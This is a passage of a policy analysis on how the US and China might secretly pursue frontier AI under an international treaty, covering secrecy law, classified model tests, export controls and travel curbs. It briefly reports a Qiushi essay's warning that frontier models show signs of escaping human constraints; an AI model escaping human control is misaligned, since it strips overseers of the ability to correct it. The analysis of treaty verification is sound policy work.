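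Researchers would be harder to hide. Most workers at Oak Ridge were not famous, but rivals would notice if a few hundred well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The Soviet Union also had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed on secrets. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk but did not catch these three during the war. The project stayed hidden from most Americans and, as far as anyone knows, from Germany. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it to him in July 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely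 copied an American design.

This record is discouraging for a government that wants to cheat on an AI treaty, because the project fooled the American public but not Soviet intelligence. If the Harrises are right about Chinese spies in the labs, a covert American project that recruited from those labs would probably recruit some of the spies too. China would then have a good chance of detecting the violation, but Washington might not know that China had found out. Britain did not arrest Fuchs until 1950, so American leaders overestimated their secrecy for years. A spy could also do more damage in an AI project, because a country with enough chips could run stolen weights almost at once, while the Soviet Union needed four years and a huge industrial effort to use what it had stolen.

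### Whether a state needs to control the whole process

One critic of Aschenbrenner accepts that AI will become vital to armies but doubts that it will lead to a national project. Armies also depend on electricity, yet no government put all its electrical engineers in a secret town. Governments usually leave the early steps of weapons production to private industry and guard the last few. A rival may know a great deal about metals and jet engines but still be unable to build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls most of the production chain.

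On this view, a frontier model is more like electricity than a bomb. The army would buy the model and then add its own data, plans and software in secret. The Pentagon does much the same when it runs commercial models on classified networks. Test results from 2024 gave good evidence that these additions mattered. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software work, while Devin, an agent that wrapped a model in extra software, solved about 14 percent.

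That evidence is now dated because newer models can carry out long tasks with much less custom software. More of the military value now lies in the weights, so a thief who took them would get more of it. The critic's argument is still a good reason to doubt that competition alone will produce an American Manhattan Project, but it depends on private companies continuing to build better models. If a treaty stopped them, the government would have to pay for the early steps too.

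### A science program as cover for secret work

A public project could also help a government hide a secret one. Outsiders could still see the data center, but the public project would give them an innocent explanation for its chips, electricity and guards. The United States used this kind of cover from 1959, when it began launching its first spy satellites, code-named Corona, under a supposedly scientific program called Discoverer. The launches were visible, but the government did not declassify Corona until 1995.

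Genesis could provide similar cover because its laboratories do both science and weapons work. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, calculates that nuclear weapons account for about 89 percent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027. Livermore leads ten Genesis projects, but it has not disclosed how much money each will receive or which buildings it will use. Tri-Valley CAREs warns that even basic science projects may strengthen the staff and computers that weapons designers rely on. The group's main concerns are safety and nuclear weapons, and it does not allege that Livermore is secretly training frontier AI.

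The laboratory already has a computer powerful enough to do so. El Capitan, which NNSA used to design Aires Tide, has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI calculations. At half its peak speed, it could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 26 days. Its operators would not need a new building or power line, but they would need staff with experience training frontier models and would have to give up weeks of weapons simulations.

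From what is known, Genesis does not look like a cover for a secret program. The weapons agency announced its interest in classified AI, and reporters found the Amazon pilot in public spending records. The $10 million contract is far too small to pay for frontier training. But the government currently has no treaty to evade, and a public program could later become a cover without changing its name or published projects.

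### How likely a national project is under each agreement

These rough estimates are for the United States. Without a treaty, there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that the country starts a single, state-directed frontier project within five years. Under an agreement that limits only civilian development, the chance might rise to 40 percent, because the government could no longer rely on private companies for better models. Such a project would probably hire the labs under classified contracts, so this estimate overlaps with the 65 percent chance of secret frontier training by a private lab.

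Much of a project under a civilian-only agreement would stay visible. Congress would probably debate it, at least in outline, and local people would see the construction. Researchers' moves would be hard to miss, and foreign governments could use satellites to look for large new data centers. But the public would no longer know what the models could do, how the staff tested them, or whether anything had gone wrong.

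Under a comprehensive agreement, the chance of a new covert project on the scale of the Manhattan Project is probably about 1 percent, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and inspectors would be counting them. A secret run on a computer that a weapons laboratory already owned is more likely, perhaps 3 to 5 percent. The building, electricity use and staff would look the same as before, so satellites and budget records would be little help. Inspectors would have to find out what the computer was calculating, and the MIRI draft would give them less access to military sites than to commercial ones.

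## Classifying AI research and models

Officials could also leave AI researchers at their companies and universities and forbid them by law to tell outsiders what they find. This would cost far less than a national project but would be legally difficult in the United States. Secrecy law there mostly concerns government employees, contractors and nuclear weapons, and the Constitution protects other people's right to publish.

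### Four ways to make knowledge secret

The government usually classifies information under an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* explains that presidents have issued such orders since 1940, and that the Supreme Court has said their authority comes mainly from the Constitution rather than from Congress. Under the current order, an official can classify information only if it falls into a listed category and the official can describe how its release could damage national security. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints another condition, which matters more for AI. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. An official could therefore classify research that OpenAI did under a military contract, but not a training method that OpenAI discovered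 with its own money.

Congress passed the first version of the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Under the act, information about designing nuclear weapons or making their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call this rule "born secret." Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it would cover even a discovery that a student made alone. Sharing the information is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Officials have rarely applied the act to private work. Examples that the Federation of American Scientists collected from the Energy Department's classification officials include a laser method for separating isotopes and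 some fusion research at a company called KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks it would endanger national security. Scher and colleagues note that such an order can also forbid the inventor to use the invention, and that officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. A lab can avoid such an order by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

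Export controls restrict knowledge by nationality. If an American company shares a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, the Commerce Department treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. American colleagues can still discuss the technology freely, so it isn't fully secret. The rules also generally exempt information that is already public, which makes them a poor way to stop a researcher from publishing.

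### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had used public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The department sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together. A federal judge reluctantly forbade the magazine to print it. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

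Because the case ended early, the Supreme Court never decided whether the government can make a private person's ideas secret from the start. The case gives mixed support for treating AI research the same way. A judge blocked publication, but the ban failed within months because other people could work out the same secret.

Zhang and Henderson think courts could apply the judge's reasoning to AI. If a model combined public facts into a workable bomb design, its answer might be Restricted Data. If the developer had published the weights, they might be Restricted Data too, because nobody can reliably filter what users get out of them. The energy secretary could subpoena the developer to find out. This gives officials a way to stop the release of some models without a new law, but only to protect nuclear secrets, so they could not use it to suppress a cheaper way of training a language model.

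### Academic cryptography and the 1985 directive

Cryptography is a closer precedent for AI because it too has military and commercial uses. The National Security Agency (NSA) dominated the subject in the United States until the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford and MIT began publishing powerful new methods. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that some conference papers might break arms export rules. At a conference that autumn, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' work himself to protect them from prosecution. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Davida protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order within about two months.

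In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations published *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a report covering patent secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data. The NSA then turned to a voluntary system, in which researchers could send it their papers before publication but were free to ignore its advice.

Export rules restricted cryptography for longer. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court ruled in 1996 that software can be speech, and the government later loosened the rules. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the case set no binding precedent, so the courts have not settled how far free speech protects software.

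Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government is supposed to classify it rather than use a looser restriction. Later administrations have kept this policy. But the directive defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes a company's proprietary research. It therefore favors openness for a university's published AI work but does little to protect a frontier lab's trade secrets from government restriction.

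### What officials could do without a new law

| Tool | Possible use against a private lab's own AI research |
|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | None, unless the lab works for the government or uses its secrets |
| Atomic Energy Act | Stopping a model or paper that would reveal nuclear weapons information |
| Patent secrecy order | Silencing the lab about an invention it tries to patent |
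| Export controls | Keeping unpublished weights and methods from foreigners, including the lab's own staff |

None of these would let officials impose general secrecy on a lab's algorithms. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, and that courts would presume it unconstitutional because it would block speech before publication. To defend it, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher support classifying dangerous AI research, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible. They think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights. If so, a law that kept weights secret would be more likely to survive in court than a ban on publishing papers.

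But labs already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so officials often don't need to silence them. In 2026 the government got much of the secrecy it wanted by classifying its own tests, writing privately to Anthropic, and later consulting Anthropic and OpenAI about what they would publish.

### Classified tests of commercial models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text, which sets out a process for models with strong hacking abilities:

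1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of what a model can do.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not have required licenses anyway without a law authorizing him to, and he cited none.

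Classifying the tests was legally simple because they belong to the government. The company still owns its model and can describe it to anyone, but the public cannot see the standard officials use to judge it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for this secrecy, which is that public tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok objects that outside researchers and smaller companies cannot check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok also cites news that, days after the order, the administration asked the government's civilian AI testing center to stop publishing its model assessments.

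Officials finished the framework for developers by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

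It is debatable how voluntary the process is. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and considers it a licensing system in practice. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), government pressure had already led OpenAI to let officials screen the first users of its GPT-5.6 models in June, before the framework existed, and OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. However, a developer that ignored the framework would break no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

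So far, this secrecy covers the government's assessments of commercial models, not their development. Under a treaty, it might still prevent other governments and the public from learning that the NSA had found a model dangerous enough to justify stricter international limits.

### The private letter about Fable 5

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June began with a private "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

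Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a flaw in the model's safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The secrecy did not last, because Anthropic announced the order the day it received it and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. It might have lasted longer if the letter had concerned a research method or an unreleased model, since no customers would have noticed a change.

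Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on dangerous answers it gives, and on any use of it. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a lab's foreign employees. It is less clear that export law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to include it, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not.

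In a late June letter, Commerce eased its restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also let foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use the model. Officials could restrict a lab's unpublished training methods in the same way, then decide which foreigners could work on them. That would resemble a security clearance system, though American staff would still be free to talk about the methods.

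### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses.

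The government had mentioned the findings three days earlier, in notices that are hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate if attacks would take time to develop, but outsiders cannot check because nobody has named the affected algorithms.

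No public evidence shows that officials formally classified the findings. Under the executive order, they probably could not have classified the companies' own discoveries, though they could classify the government's analysis of them. The government used a legal order against one professor in 1978 and soon had to withdraw it, but two companies kept a much bigger discovery secret in 2026 without any known order.

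The case is only modest evidence that AI research is becoming secret. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, urged everyone to move to newer standards and withheld details that would help attackers. Security researchers often do the same when they find a flaw that others need time to fix. The findings also concern cryptography rather than how to build better models. A lab that discovered a much cheaper way to train AI could make a similar arrangement with officials, but it would have less reason to announce the discovery.

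Secrecy may also delay others only briefly. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Secrecy that a treaty would require

A treaty that restricted AI research would itself require some secrecy. Article VIII of the MIRI draft bans publishing some research and forbids states to fund or teach it. Under Article IX, each state would set up a secure system for reporting and containing forbidden discoveries that researchers make by accident.

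Suppose a scientist working on a permitted medical model finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unmonitored, would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. With the new method, it could produce an equally capable model in about 73 days. If the scientist published the method, the treaty's limits on chips would be much weaker everywhere. Supporters of the treaty therefore have good reason to keep the method secret.

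They would also have to tell researchers what the law forbids. A vague ban could deter harmless work, but a precise list of forbidden methods would show a cheating government which ones to pursue. Scher and colleagues base their solution on nuclear law, where Congress names broad subjects and an agency decides what counts as secret within them. The treaty's Research Controls division would do this for AI. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website also restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

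Not all restrictions on research need secrecy. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists publicly agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists will sometimes restrain themselves. But biologists could name a dangerous experiment without giving anyone the means to do it. Describing an AI training method could be enough to let others use it, because the method may be only a few pages of mathematics.

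The MIRI draft treaty would also change who could see secret research. Ordinary classification keeps American research from China, but under the treaty, reports of accidental discoveries would go to a division in which every member state had a representative, and the Technical Body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China. If a Canadian lab found a dangerous shortcut, the report would reach the two governments best able to exploit it. Confidentiality rules might keep the method from terrorists and private companies, but they would not stop either government from using it in a covert program.

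American law on nuclear inspections suggests that this sharing would be hard to accept. When Congress prepared for wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it barred officials from giving the agency information of direct national security significance about defense and energy sites. Counsel Stack's *Protection of certain information* shows that the same law gives no permission to share Restricted Data. Nuclear inspectors can do much of their job without seeing weapon designs, because they can measure uranium and plutonium. But inspectors checking that an AI developer had used only approved methods would probably have to see some of its code.

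Critics can fairly say that such a treaty would deliberately create a body of secret AI knowledge. Supporters can reply that keeping a discovery secret is very different from using it to build a stronger model, but outsiders could not easily tell which was happening. The Technical Body could help by publishing the number and general subject of the discoveries it had kept secret. The American patent office already releases yearly counts of its secrecy orders without describing the inventions.

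### How likely this route is under each agreement

These are rough guesses about what the United States would do within five years of joining. The comprehensive agreement here includes research limits like those in the MIRI draft.

| Activity | Civilian-only agreement | Comprehensive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of companies' models | Almost certain, and legal | Almost certain, and legal |
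| A new law to keep some private AI research secret | About 20 percent | About 75 percent, mainly to carry out the treaty |
| Secret government-backed research into better training methods | About 90 percent, and legal | About 10 percent, in breach of the treaty |

Under a civilian-only agreement, officials would have little need for a new secrecy law, because they could bring researchers onto classified contracts and the executive order would then cover their work.

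Under a comprehensive agreement, Congress would have to restrict some private research to meet the country's obligations. If the agreement limited only chips and training runs, the chance of a new secrecy law would fall to perhaps 25 percent. The chance of secret research that breaches the treaty is higher than the 3 to 5 percent given earlier for secret training runs, because a small team needs few chips to look for better methods.

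A court ruling could make these estimates wrong. If judges struck down the secrecy law after the treaty took effect, American researchers would be free to publish methods the United States had promised to suppress, and China could read them.

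## China's secrecy law and its links between civilian and military research

American officials generally cannot classify a discovery that a lab made with its own money. China's secrecy law has no such restriction, and Chinese officials can also direct private companies informally. A Chinese lab could therefore move into secret work without a new law or a change of owner. Outsiders might take months to notice, because much of what they know about Chinese labs comes from models and papers the companies choose to publish.

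### Who can declare something secret

China's legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets on 27 February 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 May. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers matters whose disclosure might harm China's security or interests in areas such as politics, the economy, defense or foreign affairs. Its subjects include science and technology, and the national secrecy administration can add others. A cheaper way of training AI models could therefore qualify as a state secret because of its economic value alone.

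NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) compares the 2010 and 2024 texts of China's secrecy law. In both, central and provincial bodies can classify information at any of three levels, and city governments can use the lower two. They can also authorize other organizations to classify. If an organization without this power thinks it has produced a secret, it must first protect the information and then immediately ask a higher body to decide. An organization working on someone else's secret gives its own results the same level of secrecy.

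Since 2024, secrecy officials can also grant the power to classify information directly to an organization in special circumstances, when the ordinary channels do not work. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, warns that this makes it harder to know what is secret, so people will censor themselves. Officials could presumably use the provision to let an AI company classify its own research, but there is no public sign that they have.

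Another 2024 addition concerns data that becomes a state secret only when combined. The American government made a similar argument in 1979 about the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, but it had to persuade a judge. In China, the secrecy administration settles disputes over what is secret.

Article 64 adds a lesser category called "work secrets", which covers matters that an organization produces or obtains in carrying out its functions. These are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. Separate rules are supposed to supply the details. WilmerHale warns that officials could stretch the term to cover ordinary business research. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* takes the opposite view, that the revision mostly clarifies the text.

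Article 7 supports a narrow reading because it limits the relevant organizations to state bodies and others that handle state secrets. A private lab's training method would probably not be a work secret, but a government agency's unpublished test of the lab's model could be.

### What companies and their staff must do

The 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. A company that develops weapons or builds classified computer systems needs an official secrecy qualification, much as an American contractor needs a facility clearance. An agency that hires a company for secret work must sign a secrecy agreement with it.

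The company's cleared staff fall into three grades according to how much they know. They go through vetting and training, sign a pledge, and need permission to leave the country. After they leave the job, the rules limit where they can work during a cooling-off period. Staff already needed permission to travel in 2010, and the 2024 revision extended the travel limits to the cooling-off period.

Implementing rules for China's State Secrets Law took effect on 1 September 2024. They require bodies with the power to classify information to list their secrets (China Justice Observer, *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law*, 2024). If such a list included AI training methods, foreigners would be unlikely to see it.

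### How civilian research reaches the military

**Military-civil fusion** is China's policy of having the civilian economy and the armed forces share technology, people and facilities. Earlier leaders had similar programs, but President Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 he set up a commission to run it, with himself as chairman.

A civilian AI lab's work can reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in several ways:

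- The PLA buys a product or service from the lab.
- The lab does joint research with a military institute, or with one of the civilian universities that specialize in defense work.
- The PLA downloads weights that the lab has published, without asking or telling it.
- Officials compel the lab to help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian property once it has declared a defense mobilization.

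Scholars disagree about how well the policy works. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021) argued that much of it was still aspirational, disputing American officials' frequent claim that it gives the PLA almost any civilian technology it wants. They wrote that private companies had trouble breaking into a market dominated by state-owned arms makers, and that the United States had long encouraged the same kind of cooperation between its own companies and armed forces.

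Later procurement data suggests that those barriers have weakened somewhat. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that declared no state ownership, many of them founded after 2010. The old state-owned contractors were still the leading suppliers, however.

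The study is good evidence that private AI companies sell to the PLA. It is much weaker evidence about frontier development, because most of these suppliers are small specialist firms rather than the labs that train China's best models. It also relies on public notices, which would not include the most secret contracts.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. Since 2025 it has applied similar controls to private AI firms, at first through advice and informal orders.

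In 2025, Chinese officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not forbid travel there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Stricter controls began at DeepSeek early in 2026. Other private companies then asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

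Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that by 26 May some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. The sources said officials chose individuals for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission.

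Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, is an example of what worried officials. The American company Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Officials also barred two founders from leaving China. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese trade-security center, dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026.

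Premier Li Qiang then signed a general regulation in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September. Officials can now impose exit bans on citizens who break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security," AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. They do not have to tell the person about the ban if doing so might harm national security or an investigation, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026).

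宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the regulation does not require every traveler to get permission but connects personal travel to technology export controls. China's immigration agency has also said that it will not restrict normal travel (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026)). But the regulation's wording is vague, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how officials use the power only after officials had used it.

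On 28 September Bloomberg reported a further expansion of the travel restrictions, under which the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. It also reported that officials planned to add more people over time. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted employee's family.

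Neither law clearly covers the approvals that Bloomberg describes. The secrecy law requires permission for people in classified posts, while the September regulation mainly targets people who have broken a rule or threaten security. Officials may have quietly given these researchers classified status, which would suggest that some frontier work is already secret. Or they may have given the companies orders without relying on a published law. The second explanation seems more likely, since Bloomberg's sources described officials picking out individuals, but nobody has published the orders.

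The controls also make it harder to infer a secret project from researchers' absence at foreign conferences after a treaty takes effect. Rivals would suspect such a project if leading American researchers suddenly stopped attending, but Chinese researchers may already be staying home for other reasons.

### Signs of military involvement

The Cairo Review states that there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, whose engineers worked inside the National Security Agency.

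There is some evidence against this, although it falls short of proof:

- In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, on its trade blacklist for helping to modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.
- In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that PLA procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not confirm the claims independently.
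- In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

The first two items come from a government with an interest in restricting these companies. The tenders are more neutral evidence, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore shows that the PLA wants the model, but not that the company is helping. American forces could also use a Chinese open model without its developer's help.

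The Cairo Review's claim of "no evidence" is therefore too strong. A fairer summary is that the PLA uses Chinese frontier models, but nobody has publicly shown that a leading lab has trained one for the PLA. This lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it would be in the United States, where the Pentagon announces many of its AI agreements and journalists can sue for the documents.

### How quickly open labs could become secret

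Chinese labs are the most open in the world in sharing their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their best models, often with detailed technical papers, so foreign researchers can test them. Most of these companies are privately owned. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts.

Private ownership also limits what officials know. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing the technology site Gizmodo, reports that in September China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If the report is right, the regulator did not already know what was happening inside two of the country's most important labs.

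But published weights show only the models a company chose to release. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while continuing to publish smaller ones. A lab could also release its second-best model and reserve its best for the government.

The openness could end quickly too. Suppose a lab usually publishes a model every three months, and outsiders become suspicious after six months without one. In those six months, about 13,000 H100s could complete roughly one run of 10²⁶ FLOP at standard precision, or two at the lower precision that the MIRI draft assumes. Even then, the gap would not prove that the lab had moved its work into secret, because companies also stop publishing their models for commercial reasons.

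State-built computing centers could make a secret training run easier to arrange. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies is pressing them to expand their computing capacity. The current five-year plan calls for the government to buy and lease computing power, and for a national system to monitor it and direct its use. Since 2022 the government has also steered new data centers toward eight regional hubs.

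These projects are public and have obvious civilian uses. They matter for secrecy because an official who assigns computing power could give thousands of chips to a secret project without buying or building anything. The same monitoring system could also help China comply with a treaty, because a government that knows where its large clusters are and what they are doing could prepare the MIRI draft's register more easily than one that has to ask private owners.

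### When Beijing might take more control

The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering." Officials can influence a company through licenses, data rules, purchasing, access to computing power and the Communist Party's own channels. The article lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable, and the lab resists official guidance.
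2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or social unrest.
3. A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. The state loses control of computing power, perhaps because labs use foreign clusters or foreign capital.

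Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over who gets computing power, and partnerships with state companies or national laboratories. It would formally seize a company only if these measures failed. The travel limits and the Manus case suggest that officials are willing to act before any of the five conditions is fully met.

A comprehensive agreement would make some of these conditions less likely. The fourth would be much less likely if inspectors could confirm that American labs had stopped frontier development, and a register of large clusters would reduce the likelihood of the fifth. An agreement that covered only civilian work might make such conditions more likely, because Chinese leaders would assume that the Pentagon was continuing frontier development and would have little reason to leave their best researchers in private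 companies.

The main risk of tighter control is damage to the labs. China's frontier companies depend on young engineers who can move between firms, follow foreign research and make money. According to the Cairo Review, a nationalized lab could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The travel limits create the same problem on a smaller scale, because ambitious engineers may leave the country before they become important enough for officials to stop them.

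### Whether Beijing would want the limits to hold

A government that feared advanced AI would have less reason to cheat on international limits, and official Chinese writing grew more alarmed in late 2026. In November the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. In LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

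On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

The *Qiushi* essay matters because the Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials. It suggests that officials in Beijing can now discuss the danger of losing control of AI, and perhaps that senior leaders want them to take it seriously. But China has not offered to cap its own training runs, and in September its foreign ministry had called Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown fearmongering. The two statements are compatible if Beijing worries about the technology but distrusts limits proposed by an American company.

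China might also want an agreement for strategic reasons, because a verified halt would stop the United States from extending its lead. Beijing would therefore have a motive to insist that Washington comply, but it would also have a chance to catch up in secret, as in Gan's model. The alarm in *Qiushi* would make Beijing less tempted to do so, though it could also lead the government to tighten its control of the labs.

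### How the Chinese route differs from the American ones

American soft nationalization has produced lawsuits, leaked letters and arguments in Congress, often within days. A Chinese official who wanted a lab to start secret work could probably arrange it in a private meeting. The secrecy law already covers science and technology, companies can already get secrecy qualifications, and founders who objected would have little chance in court. Even so, people told Bloomberg about the travel limits within months. A secret training program would involve many of the same people, though they would face greater danger if they talked.

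An absence of leaks is therefore weaker evidence that China has no covert program than that the United States has none. Suppose an analyst gives each country a 10 percent chance of running one, and thinks an American program would have a 60 percent chance of leaking within five years and a Chinese program a 30 percent chance. After five years without a leak, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent for the United States but only to about 7 percent for China. The leak rates are guesses, but the estimate for China would still be higher as long as Chinese programs were less likely to leak.

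The chance that China would conduct secret frontier training within five years is perhaps 80 percent under a civilian-only agreement, compared with about 65 percent for secret training by a private lab in the United States. Under a comprehensive agreement, the chance for China falls to perhaps 5 to 8 percent, slightly above the American figure. Chinese courts and newspapers would do less than American ones to prevent or expose a violation, but China has fewer advanced chips to spare, and hiding them would be difficult if other countries could track what its factories produced.

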